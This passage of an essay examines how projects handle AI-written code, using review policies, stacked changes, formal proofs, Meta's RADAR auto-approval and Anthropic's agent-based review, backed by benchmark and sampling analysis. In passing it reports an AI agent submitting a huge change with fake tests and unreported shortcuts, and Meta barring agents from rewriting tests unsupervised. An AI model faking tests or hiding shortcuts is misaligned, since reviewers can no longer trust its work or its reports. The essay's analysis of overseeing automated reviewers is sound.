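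The maintainers declined the change. 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request* gives their reasons as copyright, a shortage of reviewers and a poor fit with how the project works. Reymont quotes someone on the project's side who also blamed the lack of a clear policy on AI-assisted code. OCaml now has a policy that, according to a later forum thread, *Rejecting AI-generated code*, bars "low-effort productions of code that contributors do not understand".

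### Caps on size

A cap on lines of code is the easiest rule to state. LLVM, a project that many programming languages use to turn code into runnable programs, considered one. According to It's FOSS, an early draft of LLVM's AI policy limited newcomers to 150 lines, which would take about 45 minutes to read. Tests didn't count toward the limit, so nobody would have had a reason to skip them to stay under it.

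LLVM later dropped the number and now advises newcomers to start with small changes they fully understand. If a change is too much work to review, the contributor should make it smaller, simpler or more useful, and the maintainers decide whether that is enough.

A project might reasonably prefer judgement to a line count. *Smarter PR Size Labels with Weighted Scoring* (Claerhout, 2026) describes a team that labelled each change small, medium or large by the total number of lines added and deleted. A change could look enormous because it deleted an old file, which left the reviewer little to read, or because it included thorough tests. The team now counts lines in deleted files at a fifth of their full weight. Even a weighted count can't show that ten lines of encryption code are harder to judge than 500 lines of ticket prices.

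There is little evidence on whether size limits help reviewers catch more defects. Farrag cites a study by Ehsani and colleagues in which projects merged larger agent changes less often. Reviewers may have found more wrong with those changes, or may not have wanted to read them.

Since June 2026, GitHub has let projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Apache DataFusion, an open-source tool for querying data, set its limit at three. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that the project's open pull requests had risen from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and that one account had opened 12 in under three hours. The limit makes contributors choose which changes matter most to them, but the number of open pull requests was still rising in December.

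Three pull requests can still contain any amount of code. *Rendering huge pull requests in the GitHub Copilot app* (Gimeno, 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt its viewer to open a pull request of a million lines. Reading a pull request of that size at 200 lines an hour would take 5,000 hours.

### Ten small changes instead of one large one

A contributor who has to keep changes small can divide a large one into a sequence. In July 2026 GitHub began a public preview of "stacked" pull requests, in which each change builds on the one below it. GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* gives the example of an agent adding product search to a shopping site, which would have taken 1,721 lines as a single change. GitHub divides it into four layers: the product data, the search service, the chat assistant that uses the service, and the display that customers see.

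If a reviewer asks for a correction to the bottom layer, the contributor has to update the three above it before anyone can merge the whole stack. Software can do most of this and rerun the automated tests. But if the correction changes what the upper layers rely on, anyone who has already approved those layers needs to review them again.

Splitting a large change into smaller ones doesn't reduce the amount of code to read. At 200 lines an hour, a 2,000-line change takes ten hours to review, and so do ten changes of 200 lines. If the reviewer also needs ten minutes to understand the context of each small change, the total rises to 11 hours and 40 minutes. In *Stop Sending Tall PR Stacks*, Sweers (2026) complains about stacks of 15 changes, which require 15 separate reviews, and suggests a maximum of about five. Sweers prefers a single pull request made of small, logical commits, which the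 reviewer reads one at a time but approves together.

Splitting can also hide mistakes that arise between the parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and the parts in any pair might conflict. Suppose an agent adds season tickets to the theatre's website in ten changes. Each change looks sensible by itself, but the second stores prices in pence and the eighth displays them as pounds, so a £45 seat appears to cost £4,500.

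GitHub's example is meant to spare the person reviewing the display from checking the data beneath it. That saves time, but it could mean that nobody checks whether the display matches the data. A reviewer who read all 2,000 lines might also overlook a mismatch, having forgotten the early files by the end. A test that buys a season ticket and checks the displayed price would be more reliable than either reviewer.

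The inspection studies never gave some reviewers a whole change and others the same change in parts. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) comes close to that test. In its experiment, 28 professional developers and graduate students reviewed either a pull request that mixed several changes or the same work split up. Those who got the split version raised fewer false alarms, but they found no more defects and understood the purpose of the changes no better. With only 28 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

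GitHub's *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026) quotes a manager at TED who says that splitting large changes makes reviews more accurate as well as faster. The announcement promotes GitHub's own product and gives no measurements.

Splitting does make the work easier to organise. Five people can share the ten hours, and the theatre's payment specialist can read only the parts that handle payments. If the first part depends on a bad assumption, a reviewer can stop the work after one hour of reading instead of ten. A team can also revert a part that nothing else depends on and keep the rest.

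Keeping these benefits takes continuing work. Zornek (2026), in *When a Pull Request Balloons, Extract*, describes planning a refund feature in three stages: tests of the existing behaviour, then the new logic, then the screens that staff would use. The first two went through easily. The third grew past 3,000 lines because trying out the screens kept exposing gaps, so Zornek began moving the bug fixes and tests into separate changes. An agent can do this tedious sorting with little effort, but somebody still has to judge whether it has divided the work in sensible places.

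### Agreeing on a plan before any code

A project can also refuse to review code until its maintainers have accepted a plan. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a discussion on the forum of the software company Modular, a contributor describes changing how the company's standard library does hashing, which turns data into short codes for fast lookup. The contributor wrote a proposal, which the community discussed and accepted, and then built a private prototype to test the idea. A series of changes followed between May 2024 and September 2025.

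A proposal could have saved a lot of trouble in the OCaml case. The maintainers could have explained that others were already doing the work, and discussed who would look after the new code, before they had 13,000 lines to read.

Several people sent patches to make DataFusion handle particular kinds of subquery (a query inside another query). According to Lamb, each patch added a special case and introduced new bugs that produced wrong results. Reviewing each change separately couldn't solve this problem. The maintainers stopped accepting the patches and began working on a general design.

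Reymont objects that planning first wastes what agents are good at. An agent can turn a short request into working code, while projects want a long discussion and agreement before anyone submits an implementation. Reymont has a point, since a prototype that takes an afternoon may answer questions people could argue about for weeks. But the project doesn't have to merge the prototype. The Modular contributor used one to test the proposal and then submitted the real work in pieces.

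There is little evidence on how well requiring plan approval works. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but that doesn't show that the code written afterwards has fewer defects, and someone still has to check the code.

### Making the contributor explain the change

Several large projects allow AI-written code but require a person to understand it. LLVM's contributors must read everything an AI has written for them before asking anyone else to review it, and be able to answer questions about it. LLVM strongly recommends that they write the description of a change themselves, and it bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval. Schmalbach reports that contributors to Kubernetes, which runs software across many computers, must similarly test, understand and explain AI-assisted changes and deal with reviewers' comments personally.

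Such policies spread partly by copying. In May 2026, *doc: add an AI contribution policy* (willcl-ark, 2026) proposed one for Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software. The proposal adapted the policy of the search tool ripgrep, which had adapted its own from uv, a Python project manager.

The requirement shifts some of the work back to the person who asked for the code, and it can also make the code shorter. Lamb asked one DataFusion contributor to read the agent's long comments and put them in their own words. After a few rounds, the change had shrunk by 24%, from 1,526 added lines to 1,164, which would still take almost six hours to read. In another case, Lamb pushed for a clearer demonstration of what a change did, and over 1,200 lines became 191. Lamb chose these examples to show the method working, and a shorter change doesn't necessarily contain fewer defects, but a reviewer can review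 191 lines carefully in an hour.

A contributor can easily evade the rule by pasting the reviewer's question into an agent and sending back the answer. LLVM tells people not to do this, and Lamb closes pull requests when the replies are clearly unedited agent output, but a fluent answer in a plain style would be hard to spot. A false explanation could even make the reviewer less critical, which was the worry about authors' notes at Cisco.

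Many contributors don't disclose that they used AI. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that contributors had disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. The disclosure rate for all AI-assisted work is probably higher, because people who disclose may also be more careful and so have fewer pull requests flagged.

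A contributor can also sincerely but wrongly believe that they understand a change. Reymont claimed to understand the OCaml change but couldn't explain the names in its files. Specific questions therefore help more than a general request for an explanation. The theatre's reviewer might ask what happens when one customer buys tickets for two shows within a minute, and then try it to check the answer.

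### Refusing what reviewers can't read

A reviewer can reject a change without finding a bug in it. In *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, a discussion of a tool for the Julia language, a maintainer closed a huge AI-written change, complaining of 20,000 lines of unreviewed code with fake tests, and invited the contributor to send separate changes that each did one thing. The contributor had forgotten to ask the agent, at the end, whether it had taken any shortcuts.

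LLVM makes it easier for its maintainers to refuse changes that take more effort to review than they are worth. It gives them a standard reply to paste and a label for such changes, "extractive". The contributor then has to show why the change is worth reviewing. This helps because reviewers otherwise tend to give complex code the benefit of the doubt, as the earlier experiment on complexity showed.

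Refusing a change is harder inside a company than in an open-source project. An open-source maintainer who rejects a change loses only a feature that a stranger wanted, but an engineer at the theatre who does so may delay something the manager has promised for Friday.

Some projects refuse all AI-written code. On 2 December 2026, the catalogue Open Source Says No listed 30 with bans, including OpenJDK (the main version of Java), the browser engine Servo and the video downloader yt-dlp. Others have stopped accepting any outside contributions, according to *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2026).

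A ban on AI-written changes gives reviewers less to read, but it doesn't select for changes they can understand. It excludes a clear ten-line fix by an agent and allows a tangled one by a person. Projects may have other reasons for a ban, such as OpenJDK's concern about copyright. Bans are also hard to enforce, and OpenJDK concedes in its guidance that reviewers can't reliably tell AI-written content from human work. In the OCaml discussion, one participant who also teaches programming found the idea of policing AI use exhausting and preferred rules about the quality of the result. I think such rules are better than a ban for keeping review meaningful.

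### Reading a specification instead of the code

Unlike these rules, formal verification lets people read a specification instead of the code. The specification states exactly what the code must do, in a language a computer can process. The programmer or agent supplies the code and a proof that it meets the specification. Another program checks the proof, so nobody needs to read the code to know that it meets the specification, even if it is long and tangled. The proof covers every input the specification allows, not just the cases someone thought to test.

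People need to read the specification carefully. Suppose an agent must write a function to sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the numbers in the output never decrease. A function that always returns an empty list would meet this specification. The table adds one requirement at a time and shows what could still go wrong when the input is 3, 1, 3.

| Requirement added | A wrong output that still passes |
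|---|---|
| The numbers never decrease | An empty list |
| The output is as long as the input | 5, 6, 7 |
| Every number in the output appears in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Each number appears as often as it does in the input | None |

The first and last requirements are enough by themselves. If *a* is the input and *b* is the output, the full specification is:

**b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ, and count(x, b) = count(x, a) for every number x**

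The first version was incomplete, though nothing in it was false. Omissions are hard to notice in specifications, as they are in code, but a missing line is easier to spot in a two-line specification than in a 3,000-line change.

The theatre could make the same kind of mistake. If it specified that "the server never charges twice for the same payment request", a server that never charges anyone would satisfy the specification. Specifying that "the server never charges the same card twice within a minute" would be worse, because the proof would guarantee that customers can't quickly buy tickets for a second show.

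Mathematicians face this problem when they use proof checkers such as Lean. The checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a reader has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Omitting the word "positive" makes the statement false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so no proof will pass. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If the statement required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, it would be trivially true, because no such number exists.

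Definitions can mislead as well. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative. If the theatre's specification used natural numbers and calculated what a customer owes as the price minus the amount paid, it would hide every overpayment. A famous theorem has many expert readers who might notice such a problem, but the theatre's specification may have only one reader.

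Specifications for real software can be long. The best-known verified system is seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers verified it in 2009, when it had about 8,700 lines of C code. Its main specification was more than half as long as the code, and the proof was about 200,000 lines long.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions about everything outside the proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems. The bugs came from wrong assumptions, for example about how the surrounding, unverified software behaved.

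People once had to write most of those proofs by hand, which made verification too expensive for nearly all software. AI models can now do much of that work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for code and a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of problems in Dafny, a language in which automated tools fill in much of the proof. The rate was 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust code, and 27% in Lean.

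Models were less dependable when they had to write the specification. In *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a set of programming tasks in Lean, the best model's specification was correct and complete only about half the time. Models have become far better at formal proof since then, and they probably write better specifications too. But a proof checker can't verify that a specification matches what the customer wanted, so someone who knows what that was still has to read the specification.

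Verification therefore suits software whose purpose people can state briefly and exactly, such as sorting, encryption or reading a file format. It is even more convenient when existing code can serve as the specification. LLVM contributors use Alive2 to check that a proposed optimisation doesn't change what a program does, within limits such as how many times a loop repeats. LLVM's policy describes an Alive2 proof as "a strong signal of value and correctness".

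The same approach could recover some of the speed lost by requiring legible code. An agent that found a very fast but obscure way to sort the theatre's ticket orders could also write a slow, simple version and prove that the two always give the same result. The engineer would then need to understand only the simple version. Proof helps much less with the rest of the website, where the question is often whether customers will understand an error message or find the button for season tickets.

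## Letting machines review most changes

Few changes come with a proof, so some companies now let models approve changes that nobody has time to read. Meta has published the most detailed account of such a system, which Adams and colleagues call RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). It puts each change through a series of checks, and a change that fails any of them goes to a person.

### How RADAR decides what to merge

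RADAR first sorts changes by author and source, because each source has its own entry rules. Some changes come from programs that apply the same edit across many files. Others come from Meta's internal coding agent, RACER, which follows stored instructions called runbooks, each written for one type of job.

| Source | What must be in order beforehand | Risk score needed | Does a model read each change? | Daily cap |
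|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified transformation | A person has approved the transformation | None | No | None |
| Transformation that uses a language model | A person has approved its setup | Usually the safest 20% | Yes | None |
| RACER runbook | A clean record over 60 days | Safest 20%, or 50% for trusted runbooks | Yes | 10 to 2,000 changes |
| Human author | A suitable role and a place on an on-call rota | Safest 5% by default | Yes | None |

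A runbook's record is clean if it has caused no production incidents (failures in the live service), people have rarely reverted or rejected its changes, and enough of them have been merged to judge it by. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or touch sensitive areas. It also excludes any with words such as "test" in their names, so that no agent rewrites the tests unsupervised. A person always reviews changes to open-source code and to code covered by financial reporting law.

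The Diff Risk Score is a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause an incident. Meta sets limits on the score as percentiles, so P20 admits only the 20% of changes with the lowest predicted risk. Each part of the company can set its own limits, and one has effectively switched the score off for automated changes and relies on the next check instead.

That check is a language model that reads the code for signs of safety, such as deleted dead code, new tests or pure formatting, and signs of risk, such as logic errors, security holes or large structural changes. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person. To approve a change, the model must also report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the model is right at that confidence level.

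The automated tests must also be in an acceptable state. After approval, an agent's change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. An engineer whose change passes can merge it immediately and have a colleague read it afterwards. A change that passes a stricter set of checks can skip the later reading.

### Approving a transformation once

Suppose the theatre's code calls a function named "get_price" in 400 places, and the team wants to rename it "get_seat_price". A short program can make every replacement by one fixed rule. An engineer reads the rule, tries it on a few files and approves it. Reading the 400 edits one by one would mostly repeat that check, because they follow mechanically from the rule. Meta handles such transformations this way, and the resulting changes skip both the risk score and the model reviewer.

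A fixed rule treats every case the same, which isn't always right. If the theatre's bar has its own "get_price" function for drinks, the rule might rename that too and break the bar's till. Whoever approves the rule therefore has to think about the files it will be applied to as well as the rule itself.

Approval doesn't carry over in the same way when a language model makes the edits, because the model may edit the 300th file differently from the first. Meta runs each of those changes through the risk score and the model reviewer.

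### What RADAR's results can show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, handling as many as 25,000 in a day. If a person had spent ten minutes on each merged change, the work would have taken about 55,000 hours. Changes that RADAR reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate.

These ratios don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it picks the changes least likely to cause trouble. A junior engineer who checks only the theatre's opening times will have a better record than a senior one who checks payments. Adams and colleagues give an example in which Meta's risk score flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would contain the remaining 40% of incident-causing changes, so a flagged change would be, on average, 13.5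 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. RADAR's limits are usually much stricter, and it has many other entry rules, so a large gap would probably appear even if the model reviewer approved everything it saw.

The incident and revert ratios are also based on all the changes RADAR reviewed, although it merged only 62% of them and an unmerged change can't cause an incident. If the other 38% never reached the live service, the incident rate per merged change would be about 1/31 of the rate for other changes instead of 1/50, and the revert rate would be just over half instead of a third. The correction would be smaller if people later merged some of that 38%, or if the figures for other changes also include abandoned work.

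Adams and colleagues say in a footnote that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is the most direct evidence that removing human reviewers did no harm. But it depends on the company's own judgement in hindsight, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents.

Meta relaxed one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. The before-and-after comparison adds little, because the paper gives no approval rate under the old limit. Its revert and incident figures also cover the whole period, so they can't show whether safety got worse after Meta relaxed the limit.

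The paper also describes a difference-in-differences analysis of speed, the kind of comparison the Harvard study used, but doesn't give the statistical model. It reports that RADAR's changes spent 35% less time in review than changes reviewed by people, and that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so perhaps the figure means that changes reviewed by people took 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 77%. Changes probably move faster when nobody has to wait for a reviewer, but easy changes would also have moved faster than others with a human reviewer.

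Meta could run a much better test by sending a random half of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers before merging. If the reviewers found almost nothing worth fixing, that would be good evidence that these changes don't need human review. The results so far support only the narrower conclusion that a company can merge hundreds of thousands of carefully selected changes without a person reviewing them and see few recorded incidents.

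### Where Anthropic keeps people

Anthropic relies more on models that look for bugs. In March 2026 it launched Code Review, which has several agents examine each pull request in parallel. According to the product's manual, *Code Review*, each agent looks for a different kind of problem, and a further step checks their findings against how the code behaves, to remove false alarms. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25.

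Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case, Code Review flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users logging in to a service, and the engineer said they would have missed it. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the true error rate may be higher because engineers may not bother to mark false alarms they ignore.

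The product found an average of 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of fewer than 50. That is at most 7.5 issues per thousand lines in the large changes and at least 10 in the small ones. As at Cisco, the lower rate doesn't show that the product missed more in the large changes.

Code Review doesn't approve or block changes, and at its launch Anthropic called approval a human decision. By October, the team that builds Claude Code was merging some changes with no human approver. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the process. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change before anyone submits it. Other agents then look for bugs and vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier judges the risk and decides whether zero, one or two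 people must approve the change. After the merge, employees use the new version before customers get it.

Some code always needs human review. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's commentary on the process, paddo (2026) lists billing, the program that updates Claude Code automatically and the files that control automated testing. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fung (2026) wants domain experts to review security-sensitive code and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of a system.

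In *Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture* (Wu, Shihipar and Willison, 2026), Wu says the team reduced human review gradually, working for more than six months before moving any of the product's outer layers to automated review alone. People reviewed everything at first, and the team dropped that requirement for particular files once the automated reviewer was catching all the problems people found there. Core code, including the standing instructions Claude Code gives its model, still needs its owners' approval.

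From June to September, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, and the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would have risen by a fifth. The lower share is encouraging, but the models that write the code also improved over those months, and the September changes had less time to cause trouble. The team may also repair some bad changes instead of reverting them.

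Models now often respond to reviews as well. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, says that an agent on the team commonly fixes the problems a reviewer finds before the change's author gets back. In one case, the agent and the reviewer went through more than fifty rounds overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

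### The first trained critics

Companies were training models to criticise code well before agents could do a week's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and they wrote a description of each bug. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that people rated highly.

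CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. When ChatGPT's code contained its own mistakes, rather than inserted ones, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

Other contractors wrote their reviews with CriticGPT's comments already filled in, and could edit, delete or add to them. Their reviews missed fewer serious problems than those of people working alone, but no fewer than CriticGPT's own. The contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms, although their reviews still contained more of them than reviews written without the model. They often deleted comments, and added new ones less often. People who started from GPT-4's reviews in the earlier experiment did much the same.

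The paper's clearest comparison of people with and without a critic uses ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem in such an answer, a contractor who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. But CriticGPT had picked out the answers behind the 24%, so that figure reflects both its skill at choosing what to recheck and its help to the person checking. Most of those answers weren't code, and the code in the main experiments was short and came without a surrounding project.

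### How many bugs today's reviewers find

The most informative current test is CRBugBench, described in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Reviewers caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were found afterwards. Each agent saw the project as it stood at the time and wrote a list of findings without knowing there was a bug.

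The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases, at about $3 per case. It found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7% overall. Models newer than those tested probably do better.

Yang and colleagues also report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and people and the agent together catch 82.1%. They calculated both figures without running an experiment with people. The 50% follows from their decision to take half the bugs from those human reviewers had caught and half from those they had missed. The useful result is that the agent found 64.2% of the missed bugs, which brings the combined figure to 82.1%.

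The agents scored up to 25.5% lower on 800 changes from two large private projects. Only 23% of the bugs in those changes were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Bugs were also harder to find in larger changes and in changes meant to fix another bug. Yang and colleagues suggest that a reviewing agent concentrates on whether the fix works and overlooks what else it breaks. For example, an agent might confirm that the theatre's fix stops double charges but overlook its effect on a customer who buys tickets for two shows.

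The six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of their reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent three-quarters of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. The author's explanation sometimes misled them. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the description both stated what the code was supposed to do.

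Agents score lower on other benchmarks. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, traced 584 known defects to the changes that introduced them, and the best agents detected about a third. Bugs that escape review are harder to find, so 64.2% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs. Differences in the models and the defects may explain the rest of the gap. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that agents, including Claude Code and Codex, raised about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. An agent that misses some of those issues can still find real bugs that the reviewers overlooked.

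CRBugBench doesn't count false alarms. Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, but each change had only one known bug, so the other findings may be real problems or false alarms. Yang and colleagues conclude that their evidence supports merging without human review only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm.

### When the writer and the reviewer miss the same things

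Many companies have agents review their own code, as the LeadDev survey found, but a second check adds most when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share *m* of the bugs, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same bugs. Then:

**share both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)**

If two models each miss 40% of errors, together they miss 16% when their misses are independent, 28% when the correlation is 0.5 and 40% when it is 1. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same family of models are close to a correlation of 1, because their training is so similar. With no separate specification, the reviewer can only check the code against itself.

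Measurements suggest that the overlap is real but smaller. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude. When the same model reviewed the work in two separate sessions, 52% of the errors found by either session were found by both. For pairs of different models, the overlap was 37–46%. Two reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

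The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The experiment is also small, and Song says that the records for the same-model reviews include no raw output.

Review by a different model can also make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two models wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer checked each solution and could rewrite it, but couldn't run the code. The table shows the share of solutions that were correct.

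| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When reviewing Claude's solutions, GPT-5.5 repaired 3 wrong ones and broke 13 correct ones, while Claude repaired 3 and broke 3. GPT-5.5 did improve its own solutions considerably, so it didn't always repeat its mistakes. In these results, the reviewer's skill relative to the writer's mattered more than whether they were different models.

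CRBugBench supports the same conclusion. Three combined reviews from different models found slightly fewer bugs than three from GPT-5.6 Sol. But many of the benchmark's code changes were written before coding agents existed, so the result is only weak evidence about models that review their own code.

The developer paddo found more encouraging evidence in logs from real work. In 51 cases, a different model reviewed a change after Claude had, and in 29 of them it found a serious bug, including a refund that the code counted twice. All the reviewers in Anthropic's process are Claude models, and paddo recommends adding one from another company. The 29 reviews covered only about ten changes, though, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. The developer also didn't compare the results with a second review by Claude, which might have found many of the same bugs.

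The overlap in models' mistakes could grow as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer to a question, and that more accurate models do so more often. The mistakes that stronger coding agents still make may likewise be ones that other strong models make, though the paper's questions were not code reviews.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models judge their own code more leniently in the conversation where they wrote it than in a fresh one, so starting a new session for the review also helps.

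Human reviewers' mistakes may overlap less with those of agents. Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were better than agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs. A person who checks the code's structure may therefore add more than another search for crashes. Even so, a human reviewer may add little. In the permission-prompt study, the testers stopped very few of the commands that the classifier had missed.

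### How many changes people would need to sample

If models approve most changes, people can check the models' reviews by reading a random sample of the approved changes. If a share *p* of those changes is bad, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no bad ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad change, (1 − p)ⁿ must be 5% or less, so *n* must be about 3 ÷ p.

| Bad changes | Changes to read | Time at ten minutes each |
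|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 499 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4,993 hours |

Reading 100 changes and finding nothing wrong shows only that the share of bad ones is probably below 3%. To show that it is probably below 0.1%, Meta would need to read about 12% of the changes RADAR handles on its busiest days. A theatre that merges 20 changes a day would need five months to produce a big enough sample, even if someone read every change.

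These numbers hold only if people recognise every bad change they read. If they recognised only 39%, as in the experiment with silent defects, a team would need to read about 7,700 changes to have a 95% chance of catching a bad one.

Finding one bad change also doesn't show that the reviewer has got worse. Suppose one in 1,000 of the changes it approves is normally bad, and with a new model that rises to two. A sample of 3,000 approved changes would contain three bad ones on average with the old model and six with the new one. But chance alone would produce six or more about 8% of the time with the old model, and three or fewer about 15% of the time with the new one. To have roughly an 80% chance of noticing the doubling, with few false alarms, a team would need to read about 9,000 changes and recognise every bad one, and customers may notice the problem before the team finishes.

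A team can find bad changes with less reading by focusing on the riskiest ones. If the riskiest tenth of approved changes contained 60% of the bad ones, as in Meta's example of its risk score, reading about 500 changes from that tenth would give the same 95% chance of finding at least one bad change as reading 3,000 chosen at random. But this would miss bad changes wrongly scored as safe, so some of the sample should still be random.

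Testing the automated reviewer on changes with known defects takes far less of people's time. If it normally catches 70 of 100 defects and a new version catches 50, the team can see the drop in an afternoon. The Claude Code team adds the change behind each past incident to a test set and, according to paddo, drops any revision to the reviewer that doesn't raise its score. Such a set contains only failures that someone has already noticed, so a reviewer could improve on it every month and still miss a new kind of mistake. That is why it's still worth spending some of the time that automated review saves on reading randomly chosen changes.

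## What is lost when people stop reading the changes

Testing an automated reviewer on known defects measures how well it finds bugs, but not what a team stops learning when nobody reads the code. Newman and colleagues list the goals of code review as finding defects, improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping people aware of each other's work and sharing ownership of the code. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites a 2013 Microsoft study to support the view that review was never only about bugs. A reviewer may also notice that an agent has solved the wrong problem. An approval gives the team someone to hold responsible and AI companies a record they can use in training.

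### Catching defects after release

Tests, monitoring and staged releases can catch many of the defects that a reader would have found. Without anyone having to understand the code, the theatre could send 5% of its customers to the new version of its website and revert the change if failed or repeated charges increased.

It works best for failures that are common and easy to see. Suppose a bug affects one purchase in 2,000, and the theatre handles 500 purchases on the new version before releasing it to everyone. The chance that none of those purchases hits the bug is about 78%, by the same calculation as for sampling changes. The theatre would need about 6,000 purchases for a 95% chance of the bug occurring at least once.

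Somebody also has to recognise the failure. A customer whose refund is £3 too small may never complain. Security holes are even harder to catch this way, because they cause no visible trouble until an attacker uses them.

### Knowing how the system works

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses the term "cognitive debt" for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software. It points out that no single person ever had to understand a whole system. The team's members need to understand enough between them to change the system safely. One of the theatre's engineers might know the payment code and another the seating plan. If an agent rewrites the payment code and nobody reads it, the team may no longer have anyone who knows how payments work.

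Newman and colleagues asked developers whether review had become less valuable for learning new ways to code. Half of those who answered said it had, while 28% disagreed. These answers reflect developers' impressions, so experiments that test understanding are more informative.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 students, academics and developers to write one short piece of Java themselves and another with the help of an AI chat. The researchers then planted small errors in both, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked people to find them. On average, people searched the code they had written themselves 20% faster than the AI-assisted code and found 11% more of the errors. Those who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

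The gap is modest, but each task involved a single function, and people saw the code again in the same session. They had also written the prompts and fitted the AI's code into place, so they knew more about it than someone who merges an agent's overnight work unread. On the other hand, the model was fairly small and often needed correcting, which may have forced people to think about the code.

Oertel and colleagues describe earlier studies with mixed results. In a study of 54 students, those who built a website with a coding agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. A study of 21 people found no major difference in understanding with and without AI. In a study of 15 people, GitHub Copilot improved performance but not understanding, though those who frequently checked its work tended to understand more. Understanding may therefore depend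 as much on how people use the tools as on whether they use them.

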